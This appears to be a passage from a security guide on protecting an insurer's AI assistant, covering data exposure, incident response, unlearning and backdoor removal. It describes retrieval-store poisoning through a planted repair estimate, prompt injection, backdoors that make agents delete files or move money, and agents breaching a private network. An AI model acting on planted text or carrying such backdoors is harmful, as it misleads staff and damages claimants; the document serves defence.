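Suppose a single service account, which is an account for software rather than a person, runs the assistant, the indexing software and the nightly copying job. Sharing an account in this way saves setting up three. It can read:

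| Store | Claims it holds |
|---|---|
| Data lake | 260,000 |
| Claims database | 212,000 |
| Retrieval store | 60,000 |
| Prompt logs | 30,000 |
| Sent mail | 15,000 |
| Agent memory | 8,000 |
| Total copies | 585,000 |

The same claim appears in several stores, so the total of 585,000 overstates how many claimants are at risk. The lake holds every claim in the other stores, plus the 48,000 old ones, so the account exposes 260,000 different claims. The insurer needs the 260,000 figure to know how many claimants a theft could affect, and the 585,000 total to know how many copies it might have to check for tampering.

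The insurer can now compare ways of reducing the damage:

| What the thief controls | Copies exposed | Different claims exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The shared account | 585,000 | 260,000 |
| The shared account, after the insurer deletes old claims from the lake | 537,000 | 212,000 |
| A separate account for the assistant, with no access to the lake or logs | 295,000 | 212,000 |
| The password of a handler limited to 40 open cases | Up to 160 | 40 |
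| A 15-minute pass for the case in hand | Up to 4 | 1 |

Giving the assistant a separate account halves the number of copies but still exposes every claim in the database. It also lets defenders tell from the logs whether the assistant or the copying job opened a file. A pass limited to a single case reduces exposure much more. The insurer's software issues this pass to the assistant when a handler opens the case, and it soon expires.

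One stolen pass exposes one claim. A thief who controlled the assistant's server for a day could collect a pass for each case that handlers opened, perhaps 4,000. That is still far fewer than 260,000, and it gives the security team time to respond. The software that issues the passes can open every claim in the database, so the insurer has to guard it closely. It is easier to guard than the assistant because it is a small program that never reads a claimant's email.

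A theft in August 2025 shows how much data attackers can reach through one integration. According to *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, an article by Kovalsky, an engineer at the security vendor Netskope, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that companies had connected to their customer databases. They used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations, then searched that data for more credentials. Counting only those customer databases would have underestimated what the attackers could reach.

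After a break-in, the blast radius is an upper limit on what the thief saw. Access logs can lower that limit by showing which records the thief opened. Without logs, the insurer may have to treat all 260,000 claims as exposed while legal deadlines for notifying people are already running.

### Does mapping reduce losses?

The best-known figures come from the annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report, which the Ponemon Institute researches and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). ComplexDiscovery reports that the study draws on 3,558 interviews and that IBM sells the kinds of product the findings favour.

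About one in five of these organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications. Of those, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Security incidents involving unapproved AI tools affected 43% of organisations, up from 20% a year earlier. These incidents cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Only 29% of organisations regularly checked for unapproved AI. Breaches of data spread over several locations took longest to find and contain, at 256 days, but this was only slightly above the overall average of 247.

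The 92% should be compared with the rate among organisations that had no AI breach. Only 40% of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. If both questions measured the same thing, about half of the organisations with no AI breach lacked controls. The difference may be real, but people whose AI has just been attacked are also more likely to decide that their controls were not "proper".

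The report's closest factor to a missing data map is probably a lack of visibility into the number and location of applications, which was associated with costs $201,165 above the average. This doesn't show that a map would have saved the money, because the report looks at each factor in isolation, and a company that keeps track of its applications probably also has more security staff and better backups. Every organisation in the sample had been breached, so the figures can't show whether mapping prevents breaches. A good map could even make a breach look more expensive, because the company would find more of the lost records and notify more people.

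IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) says its researchers did not choose organisations at random, so margins of error don't apply, and that the sample probably leans towards companies with mature security programmes. They estimated costs from interviews, not accounts. They recruit different organisations each year, so the rise from 20% to 43% compares different groups of companies. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a later version of the ComplexDiscovery article, notes that IBM published only 20 of the 30 cost factors it analysed.

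The insurer shouldn't use the report's cost per record to price its own risk either. The largest breach in the 2025 edition involved 113,620 records, less than half of what the shared account exposes, and the report warns against scaling its cost per record up to breaches of millions. The calculation for the shared account is a better argument for mapping because it shows how much a theft could expose and which change would reduce that most, though not how likely a theft is.

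### Where a map falls short

Maps go out of date, and an old one can give defenders false confidence. Kovalsky uses the term "authority drift" for the way an agent's access grows as developers connect it to new tools and nobody reviews the total. A map that someone fills in by hand once a year will miss most of this growth. The insurer should generate the lists of readers and writers from live permissions every night and have owners confirm the rest of the map on a fixed date.

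The insurer can also test the map. An engineer could put a fictitious claim with a distinctive phrase into the claims database, wait a month and search every system for the phrase. If a copy turns up somewhere the map doesn't list, the map is missing an entry. The engineer can't search the labelling contractor's computers or a claims handler's chatbot account, so for those the insurer has to rely on contracts and on asking people.

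A central map would also help a thief, who could use it to find data without exploring the insurer's systems first. The insurer should limit who can read the map, log every read, leave out passwords and claimants' details, and keep the list of decoys elsewhere. It should control write access just as carefully, because an attacker who deleted an entry could hide a data store from investigators. Going without a map would do little to protect the insurer, because an AI agent can rebuild much of one within days, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, and the defenders would still have none.

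A map also can't show what a model has memorised. Lineage records can show that the surgeon's letter was in the fine-tuning set for the June version of the assistant and every version since, but not whether anyone could extract it. IBM lists model inversion, in which attackers reconstruct training data from a model's answers, as the most expensive kind of AI incident in its survey, at $6.07 million on average. The survey is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether those attackers recovered data from the weights or asked a model for documents it could retrieve.

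The insurer still needs its extraction tests with planted phone numbers to find out what its own model leaks. The map reduces the work by showing which versions to test and which records would do the most harm if leaked. If a version fails, the lineage records identify the last one trained without the letter, which the insurer can use only if somebody kept a copy.

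## How do you respond when a model or its data is attacked?

Incident response means preparing for, detecting, containing, removing and recovering from an attack. Much of this work has to happen before the attack, because nobody can create the necessary logs and clean copies afterwards.

### The response cycle

The 2012 version of the standard US guide to incident response described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced it. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents used to be fairly rare, and that a separate team usually dealt with each one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

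The new cycle has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect run continuously and support the response, which consists of Detect, Respond and Recover. Staff share lessons from any function as soon as they learn them, instead of waiting for a final review.

The revision leaves out detailed technical instructions, because they change too quickly for one fixed publication. An engineer who needs to know how to contain a poisoned retrieval store must look elsewhere. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework, which it approved on 27 October 2025, adapts each function to AI:

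| Function | Purpose in the NIST cycle | An example for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy, roles and authority | Decide who may put new weights into service |
| Identify | Understand the current risks | List datasets, models, prompts and dependencies |
| Protect | Put safeguards in place | Encrypt checkpoints and limit access to the model |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Monitor prompts, outputs and tool calls |
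| Respond | Act on an incident | Switch to a safe copy of the model and cancel leaked keys |
| Recover | Restore what the incident damaged | Rebuild from a trusted version and test it before full service |

The framework also contains sample playbooks, which are step-by-step plans for particular incidents, written in a format that software can run. The insurer should check them before relying on them. The playbook for prompt injection begins by scanning for known attack templates, so it would probably miss an attack worded like routine office correspondence. When it finds a planted document, it filters or removes the text before alerting the security team. It has no step for copying the evidence first, although the framework's main text recommends one.

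### Who may take a model offline?

Nelson and colleagues want an organisation's policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down its technology. Senior leaders may keep that decision for themselves when a service is critical. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, the incident commander, who runs the response, is accountable for taking a model offline. An engineer carries out the decision, the legal team advises, and the communications team is told.

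That could be slow at two in the morning. The insurer could let the engineer on call pause the assistant without asking anyone, and leave longer-lasting decisions, such as returning to older weights, to the commander. A mistaken pause would slow claims handlers down for an hour or so. Microsoft similarly encourages staff to raise an alarm early, because a needless escalation does little harm compared with what a late one can do.

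ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in these fields. It found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. According to a later ISACA account of the poll, only 12% had a documented shutdown process that they tested regularly.

Part of the response may depend on a supplier. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the provider responsible for the soundness of the base model, its safety training, its standard safeguards and the servers that run it. The customer is responsible for prompts and the documents that go into them, for filtering in its own application, for compliance and for detecting incidents. The insurer runs its language model on its own servers, so it also has some of the provider's duties.

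A provider may spot an attack first because it can compare activity across many customers. The attacker may also have got in through the provider, since providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the contract state who does what, how the two sides share information, and whether the provider may act alone, for example by switching off a service to contain an attack.

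### What to log beforehand

Five items matter most for the insurer's assistant:

- The prompt, including the standing instructions that the insurer gives the model, shows what somebody asked and under what rules.
- The output has to be stored in full, because nobody can count on producing it again.
- The model version shows which weights gave the answer, and therefore which training data could have affected it.
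- The list of retrieved documents links a false answer to the text behind it.
- The tool calls show what the assistant did, as opposed to what it told the handler it had done.

Each entry also needs the time, the identity of the person or program that made the request, and a session number that links it to the mail server and database logs. The Coalition for Secure AI lists all of these, as well as measures such as response time and the number of tokens used, which can help reveal someone copying the model or trying to overload it.

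Keeping these logs conflicts with protecting privacy. Microsoft notes that AI systems often keep few records, delete them early and strip out identities, which leaves investigators with little evidence. It advises companies to resolve the conflict before an incident. The insurer already keeps the full text of prompts and outputs for a year, and it could keep a brief record of document numbers, versions and hashes for longer. After two years, that record would still show that a certain estimate influenced an answer, but not what the estimate said if the insurer had since deleted it.

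### Why the evidence is harder to interpret

With ordinary software, an engineer can usually reproduce a mistake by entering the same data again, but a language model may give a different answer each time. If a planted passage causes a false answer one time in five, an investigator who repeats the question once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ten repeats would all miss the problem about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and it takes 14 to bring that below 5%. The investigator also needs a copy of the retrieval store as it was when the question was first asked, because repeats are useless if the store has changed since then.

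Poisoned training data is harder still. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters Legal News article, warns that the poisoning may have happened weeks or months before anyone notices odd behaviour. The evidence is a statistical shift that looks much like a model's normal drift as conditions change. If the insurer's fraud model starts passing more claims from one garage, the cause may be tampered labels or better paperwork from the garage.

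The evidence may also belong to someone else. The article notes that a vendor's contract may not cover help with an investigation. If the insurer suspected a backdoor in the model it bought, the vendor would have the training data and the records of who supplied it, and might refuse to share them. Before signing, the insurer should negotiate terms such as how long the vendor keeps its records, how soon it must hand them over, and a duty to tell customers if it finds that someone has tampered with a model.

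The Legal 500's article calls attacks on AI categorically different from conventional breaches, while Microsoft holds that most of the fundamentals of incident response still apply. Microsoft is right about attacks that plant a document in the retrieval store, because investigators can identify the document from a good log and the rest of the investigation is mostly conventional. The Legal 500's article is right about poisoned training data, since no log connects an answer to the training examples that shaped it. Investigators have to infer the connection, for instance by comparing models trained with and without the suspect batch.

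AI can help the investigators read the logs, but the logs contain the attacker's text, which may steer the investigators' model as it steered the assistant. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests running such tools in isolated environments. If the insurer runs the model itself, as Hugging Face did, and gives it no tools, the evidence would also stay on the insurer's own systems.

### Copying the evidence, then containing the attack

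Containment often destroys evidence. An engineer who resets the assistant's memory to remove a false note also erases the record of what the attacker's text led it to write. The right first step depends on the type of system, and so does the evidence to copy beforehand:

| Type of system | Copy first | Then contain | What the insurer loses meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that only answers questions | Prompts, outputs, settings | Filter inputs and outputs | Some legitimate questions |
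| An assistant with memory | The whole memory | Reset the memory and isolate the session | Genuine notes |
| An assistant with a retrieval store | Documents and embeddings | Quarantine the source of the bad document | Honest documents from that source |
| An agent with tools | Tool logs and the records it changed | Disable the tools or narrow their permissions | Automation, so staff do the work by hand |
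| A model trained on bad data | The suspect weights and training set | Roll back to earlier weights | Whatever the model has learned since |

The insurer's assistant has all of these features, so several rows may apply at once. For models that only answer questions, the Coalition for Secure AI also suggests reducing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. This makes answers more consistent, but it won't help if the model consistently bases them on the planted text.

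Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel, whereas the coalition advises making copies before containment. The insurer can do both by pausing the assistant, so that it accepts no questions but its servers keep running and nothing is deleted. This stops the harm and preserves the evidence. Engineers can then copy everything, record a hash of each copy to prove later that nobody altered it, and start on the steps in the table.

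### Four ways to remove bad data from a model

Quarantining a document is enough if the model only looks it up, but not if the model has trained on it. Engineers can then repair the weights in four ways:

| Method | What engineers do | Computing needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restore a version from before the bad data arrived | Almost none | Needs a clean copy and a reliable date |
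| Full retraining | Train again without the bad data | A full training run | Slow, and works only if they find the bad data |
| Retraining one shard | Retrain only the part that learned from the bad data | A tenth of a run, with ten equal shards | They must split the model before the attack |
| Unlearning | Adjust the current weights to weaken the data's influence | Usually much less than a full run | The data's influence may return |

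Rolling back to an earlier version is the quickest option, but if the attack began months ago, there may be no clean version to restore. The insurer keeps ordinary backups for only 90 days, so it needs a separate archive of model versions. Restoring an old version can also bring back traces of data the insurer has since removed, such as the surgeon's letter.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes full retraining as the cleanest solution in principle, but often impractical for large language models because of the computing it takes. The insurer couldn't repeat the vendor's training, but it could redo its own fine-tuning from the vendor's model.

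#### What ten shards cost

Splitting the training data reduces the computation needed for retraining. Engineers divide the data into equal parts, called shards, train a separate small model on each, and combine the models' answers by voting or averaging. When they find a bad record, they retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

Suppose the insurer's fraud model takes 100 hours of computing to train on 200,000 claims, and the time is proportional to the number of claims. With ten shards, each model is trained on 20,000 claims, which takes 10 hours. Removing one bad claim therefore takes 10 hours of retraining instead of 100.

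The saving shrinks if the bad claims are scattered. If *k* bad claims fall into the shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

10 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

Five bad claims affect about 4.1 shards on average, which means 41 hours of retraining. Ten claims require 65 hours, and fifty require more than 99, at which point the insurer would save almost nothing. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor would almost certainly reach every shard.

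The insurer can avoid this by putting all the claims from one source in the same shard. It then has to choose whether to treat the claimant, the garage or the person who labelled the claim as the source, because grouping by one of them scatters claims from the others across shards.

Sharding also limits the damage before anyone notices the attack. If nine models give a fraudulent claim a score of 0.8 and the poisoned one gives it 0, the average is still 0.72. However, sharding reduces accuracy, since each model learns from a tenth of the data. The approach suits the fraud model better than the assistant, because ten written answers are harder to combine than ten scores. Ten language models would also cost about ten times as much to run as one.

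#### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts from the existing weights. In the form that Wang and colleagues describe, engineers search for new weights that minimise:

L_retain − λ × L_forget

L_retain is the model's loss on data it should keep, and L_forget is its loss on data it should forget. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the unwanted data badly, and λ sets how strongly. If λ is too large, training ruins the model. In one test, a method that did nothing to protect the retained data scored zero on both the material it should have forgotten and the material it should have kept.

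### Do unlearning and backdoor removal last?

Companies often compress a finished model by rounding its weights (quantization), and this can undo unlearning. One common 4-bit scheme rounds each weight to one of 15 evenly spaced levels. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart. Unlearning might move a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, but both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears.

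Wang and colleagues tested models that were supposed to have forgotten a set of BBC news articles. On average, the models kept about 13% of the original knowledge before 4-bit compression and about 54% after it. Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods in *DurableUn* and found that none combined effective forgetting, a useful model and resistance to 4-bit compression. Milder 8-bit compression did no harm. An insurer that tested only the full model before deploying a compressed one could miss knowledge that compression had restored.

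Some newer unlearning methods hold up better under compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting largely survived both kinds of compression, though the model lost some usefulness at 4-bit. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised the score for word-for-word recall of news articles only from 1.1 to 5.8, but the score for knowledge of their contents rose from 19.4 to 28.8. On a set of books, neither score rose. Both papers report tests of their own methods, so independent tests could be less favourable.

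Further training can also undo unlearning. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models can recover supposedly forgotten information after a little fine-tuning on related, harmless data. It concludes that common methods tend to suppress knowledge more than erase it. The insurer could cause this recovery by accident, because it regularly fine-tunes its assistant on new claims that resemble the old ones.

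Most of this research concerns copyrighted text, private facts or dangerous knowledge. Removing a backdoor is different because the defenders usually don't know the trigger, so they can't specify what the model should forget. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second backdoor, with a known trigger, into a poisoned model. They then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the original backdoor would disappear too. The original backdoors made an agent with eight billion weights take actions such as deleting files or transferring money.

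Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defenders' planted action instead. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all the remaining backdoors. When the attacker had planted several at once, adding the defenders' backdoor erased only about 36%, but the full procedure removed 19 of 21. Even where the bad behaviour had gone, the model still showed internal signs of detecting the original trigger.

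It is uncertain whether such traces matter. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied older removal methods to models, then trained them on new poisoned examples. As few as 50 examples restored the backdoor with a high success rate, while models cleaned with the paper's own method resisted longer. The comparison didn't include a model that had never been poisoned, so it can't show how much of the weakness came from leftover traces and how much from the general ease of poisoning a model. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), editing a smaller language model's weights made its internal responses to prompts with and without the trigger indistinguishable. That suggests a more thorough removal, but neither result shows what years of ordinary fine-tuning would do.

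Rollback or retraining is the safer repair for the insurer, but unlearning can keep a model in service until that repair is ready. The insurer should test an unlearned model in the compressed form that handlers will use, and again after every round of fine-tuning.

### A planted document, from alert to restart

Suppose the insurer hasn't yet separated its own guidance from claimants' documents, or limited searches to the case a handler has open. (Everything in this example is illustrative.)

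On a Monday at 9:40, a handler asks the assistant whether a windscreen claim needs an inspection. The assistant answers that claims under $1,500 don't. The handler remembers the limit as $500 and reports the answer. At 9:50, the engineer on call pauses the assistant, and handlers go back to looking things up in the claims database and the staff handbook.

According to the log, the answer drew on five passages. Four came from the insurer's guidance, and one came from a repair estimate that arrived by email 19 days earlier. One paragraph of the estimate is written in the style of the guidance and contains the false limit. The incident commander declares an incident at 10:00.

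Over the next hour, engineers copy the retrieval store with its embeddings, the logs, the original email, and the assistant's memory, standing instructions and weights. They put the copies in storage that the assistant's account can't change. At 11:00, they quarantine the estimate and disable the tools that send email and edit case records, in case the document also contained instructions. Handlers had asked for every action in the tool log, so this looks like a planted fact and not a prompt injection.

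There may be more than one planted document, so the engineers use the store's search to find passages close in meaning to the false paragraph. They find two more, in estimates for other claims. All three estimates carry the same garage's letterhead, but that doesn't prove the garage wrote them. The engineers also quarantine everything else from the three senders.

They then test whether the passages caused the false answer. On an isolated copy of the system, they ask the handler's question 50 times with the three estimates in the store and 50 times without them. The false limit appears in 31 of the answers given with the estimates and in none of those given without them. If they had asked only once with the estimates in the store, they would have had a 38% chance of seeing a correct answer and might then have dismissed the report.

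The logs show that the assistant retrieved at least one of the passages for 212 answers in the 19 days, and that 58 of those answers were followed by a windscreen payout without an inspection. Staff review all 58 cases and find that 11 needed an inspection. The others were under the real limit or had another valid reason not to need one.

The engineers also use the data map to find 17 notes in the assistant's memory that repeat the false limit. Each note records its source, so the engineers can delete these 17 and keep the rest. They also clear the cache. All three claims are still open, so none has entered the fine-tuning set, and the engineers mark them for permanent exclusion. If the claims had closed before the last round of training, the engineers would have had to consider rolling back the weights. Some handlers may now remember the false limit as a real rule, so the insurer sends a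 correction to all 300.

Before the restart, the engineers ask 100 differently worded questions about windscreen inspections and get no false limits. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a model that fails 3% of the time would answer all 100 correctly about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). For this reason, Microsoft recommends monitoring closely for a period after each stage of a repair.

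The assistant returns to service in stages. On Monday afternoon, it answers questions again, with its tools off and its guidance drawn only from a collection that staff control. On Wednesday, it can send email again, but only to verified addresses. The following Monday, it may again propose changes to case records, which handlers must approve. During that week, an alarm goes off whenever an answer about company policy cites an outside document.

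### How many organisations have practised?

The insurer handled this in a day because it had the logs and the engineer knew that pausing the assistant was allowed. ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* suggests that few organisations have rehearsed anything similar. ISACA surveyed 1,888 cybersecurity workers, 494 of them in Europe, in May 2026 and published the results in September.

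*Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents worldwide said their organisation had never run an exercise for an AI-related incident. Another 17% said their organisation included AI in broader exercises, and 8% said it ran AI incident exercises regularly. Some 48% either had no playbook for AI incidents or didn't know of one. In Europe, 71% had run no exercise, and only 3% had mature, formal plans for AI incidents.

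These answers show what staff know about their employers, and a large company may have a plan that a respondent has never seen. ISACA also sells training and qualifications in this field, so it benefits from news of a shortage. A survey by the data security company Cohesity, which Hinton also cites, gives a somewhat better picture. Of 3,200 IT and security decision-makers in 12 countries, 39% said their response and recovery plans fully covered attacks on AI systems. But Cohesity asked about plans, and it is easier to have a plan than to have tested it.

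The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a discussion exercise every quarter, as well as practical drills. The insurer could run a simple drill by planting a harmless false rule in a test copy of its retrieval store and showing an engineer only the assistant's wrong answer. It could then measure how long the engineer takes to find the rule, whether they copy the store before changing it, and whether anyone knows who is authorized to approve the restart.

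## What must a response plan change when attackers use AI?

Attackers can use AI to attack any of the insurer's systems, including those without machine learning. The response has the same phases as for any other break-in, but the insurer may have much less time for each, and outside help may be hard to find.

NIST's draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity (Megas and colleagues, December 2025) supports this view. It covers 13 parts of a response, such as containing an incident and finding its cause. For nine of them, the advice on AI-enabled attacks includes the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Most of its additions concern speed, coordination with other companies, and checking whether the attacker used AI. In November 2026, the web page for the project, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

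### The October 2026 surge

In October 2026, many of the companies that investigate break-ins had more work than they could handle. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported sharp increases, many of them between 30% and 100%, but they measured different things:

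| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times as many as a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on a year earlier, with severe incidents level |
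| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat, though billable hours rose 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat |

On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, said that when one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the criminals replied that they were too busy and would be in touch.

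The survey is good evidence that demand for help outgrew supply at many firms, but weaker evidence about the number of attacks. A victim that Sygnia turned away probably called several other firms, and each may have counted the request. News of a surge also leads companies to investigate things they would otherwise have ignored. Most of these firms sell the help they describe as scarce, so they benefit from reports of a surge, which makes the flat figures from Sophos and Huntress more persuasive.

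The survey can't show that AI caused the surge, because it doesn't compare attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't. Researchers had also just used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, which led European governments to take sites offline on 21 October. Criminals could have exploited those flaws with or without AI.

Victims often can't tell which kind of attack they have suffered. In July 2025, The Spokesman-Review's *Cybersecurity bosses are growing increasingly worried about AI attacks and misuse* covered a survey of about 110 security chiefs by the venture fund Team8. Nearly a quarter said their company had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year, and Team8 thought the true number was higher. Five months later, Boston Consulting Group's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Outpacing Defense Capabilities* (2025) put the share at 60%, based on what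 500 senior leaders believed. The two surveys asked different people, so the gap is weak evidence of how fast such attacks grew.

Rapid7's figures are the most informative because they separate severe incidents from minor ones. AI could explain a rise in minor break-ins if it makes more targets worth trying while most defences still limit the damage. News of a flaw in popular software could also explain the rise. The insurer can plan without knowing which explanation is right, since both mean more alerts and a longer wait for help.

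Megas and colleagues still want investigators to look for signs that an attacker used AI, such as unusual speed. Such signs can change the response. An automated attacker may test every stolen credential within hours, so the insurer should revoke them all at once instead of one at a time.

### Finishing before the attacker does

To protect its data, the insurer has to satisfy a simple condition:

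time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the attacker needs to reach the data

At Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling one server to joining the private network in 90 minutes. Suppose an attacker who has hijacked one of the insurer's processing workers needs just as long to reach the data lake. Here are three versions of the insurer's plan, with illustrative times in minutes:

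| Step | Manager must approve | Approval has a time limit | Software isolates the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Decide | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| Act | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 110 | 50 | 21 |

The first plan is 20 minutes too slow. If the thief can copy 2,000 claims a minute, that is enough time to take 40,000 of the 260,000 claims in the lake. The second plan stops the thief with 40 minutes to spare, but it would lose 10,000 claims to an attacker who needs only 45 minutes. The third plan would stop both attackers.

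Most of the time in the first plan is spent waiting for a decision. An SC Media article on AI-enabled incidents recommends giving each decision-maker a time limit and naming a substitute who takes over when it runs out. The substitute has to know in advance that they may have to make the decision and take the blame if it is a bad one. At the insurer, the head of claims might have five minutes to answer, and a deputy another five. After that, the engineer on call would have five minutes to decide alone.

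The insurer should also plan for its slowest realistic response. A team that usually decides in 15 minutes may need four hours on a Saturday night, which would have been too slow to stop the agents at Hugging Face.

It can also slow the attacker down. If the worker has no key to the lake, the attacker has to find another route. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), lists limiting unnecessary access and connections as the first of five actions. The others are to patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access controls, and prepare for incidents by testing response plans. The agencies say that none of this is new but all of it is now urgent. They tell organisations to assume that breaches will happen and to concentrate on fast containment and recovery. The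 three-page statement gives no target times, so the insurer has to work them out from its own systems.

### What can software shut down by itself?

Making decisions before an attack saves time during it. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), an alert for companies' lawyers and security chiefs, recommends automating containment but leaving high-impact decisions to people. The insurer can choose which actions to automate by working out how much harm each would do if the alarm were false.

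Suppose an insurer has 300 claims handlers, its staff and software start 10,000 sessions a day, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about ten a day. If each false alarm automatically ends one session and a handler loses 15 minutes, the insurer loses two and a half hours of work a day. If each one disconnects the claims database for 15 minutes, all 300 handlers stop, and the insurer loses 750 hours, nearly a third of the day's work. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but only ending a single session disrupts little enough work to automate.

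| Action | Who decides | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| End one session and cancel its pass | Software | One person logs in again |
| Isolate one processing worker | Software | Some scans wait in a queue |
| Hold an unusually large download | Software | An analyst waits for approval |
| Pause the claims assistant | Engineer on call | Handlers look things up themselves |
| Replace every credential | Incident commander | Programs fail until engineers update them |
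| Disconnect the claims database | Head of claims, then a deputy, then the engineer on call | Nobody can pay a claim |

Real attacks are rare, which makes the problem worse. If there is one malicious session a month, the detector produces about 300 false alarms for each real one, and staff may soon start to override it.

Requiring two different warning signs, such as a login from a new device followed by a large download, would reduce false alarms. If each sign appeared in 0.1% of harmless sessions and the two were unrelated, both would appear in one in a million harmless sessions, or about once every 100 days. In practice they are often related, because a handler with a new laptop may well download a lot of files. The insurer would also miss more attacks. If each sign appeared independently in 90% of attacks, both would appear in only 81%.

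An attacker could also set off the alarms deliberately. An extortionist who learned that five failed logins lock an account could lock out every handler in the company. Automatic actions should therefore expire after a short time unless a person confirms them, and the software should block only a limited number of accounts per hour and call the engineer when it reaches that limit.

Many security teams now use AI to sort alerts and recommend containment steps. Megas and colleagues advise reserving computing power for these tools, because a busy company may otherwise run short during an attack. They also want people to check the tools' estimates of how far an attack has spread, and to step in when a model's assessment is wrong. This is practical for slow decisions, such as replacing every credential, but participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people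 can react, according to MeriTalk. For the fastest steps, teams therefore have to check the tools beforehand by testing them on old logs.

### Patching faster without breaking things

Attackers now have a shorter wait for a usable flaw. The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 published software flaws by November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft's monthly security release fixed 1,235 flaws that November, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

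The Five Eyes agencies call for faster patching, especially of operational systems with long update cycles. But a patch can also help attackers by showing them what was wrong with the old version. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), Google found criminals using language models to work backwards from patches to the flaws they fix. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then at greater risk than before its release.

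A hurried patch can take down the system it is meant to protect. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within days of each other. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes a security executive who says emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

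The published causes give this theory only limited support. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, did blame the NSA's outage on a security patch. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. The aviation outage began with a router that a contractor had installed while replacing old cables. JPMorgan cited a software bug, and Apple an internal update. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack.

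Whatever caused those outages, the insurer has to choose between patching at once and testing first. It can compare the expected costs. Suppose a full test takes five days (all the figures are illustrative):

| | Public claims website | Internal reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack per day without the patch | 1% | 0.01% |
| Loss from an attack | $2 million | $2 million |
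| **Expected cost of waiting five days** | **$100,000** | **$1,000** |
| Chance that an untested patch breaks the system | 4% | 4% |
| Cost of the outage | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| **Expected cost of patching at once** | **$20,000** | **$2,000** |

The insurer should patch the website immediately and test the patch for the reporting tool before installing it. Observer points out that nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but patching the website immediately would still be the better choice if the chance of attack were a quarter as high. The calculation assumes that testing finds every fault, but Microsoft's defect went unnoticed for months. The insurer therefore needs a quick way to reverse any patch, even one it has tested.

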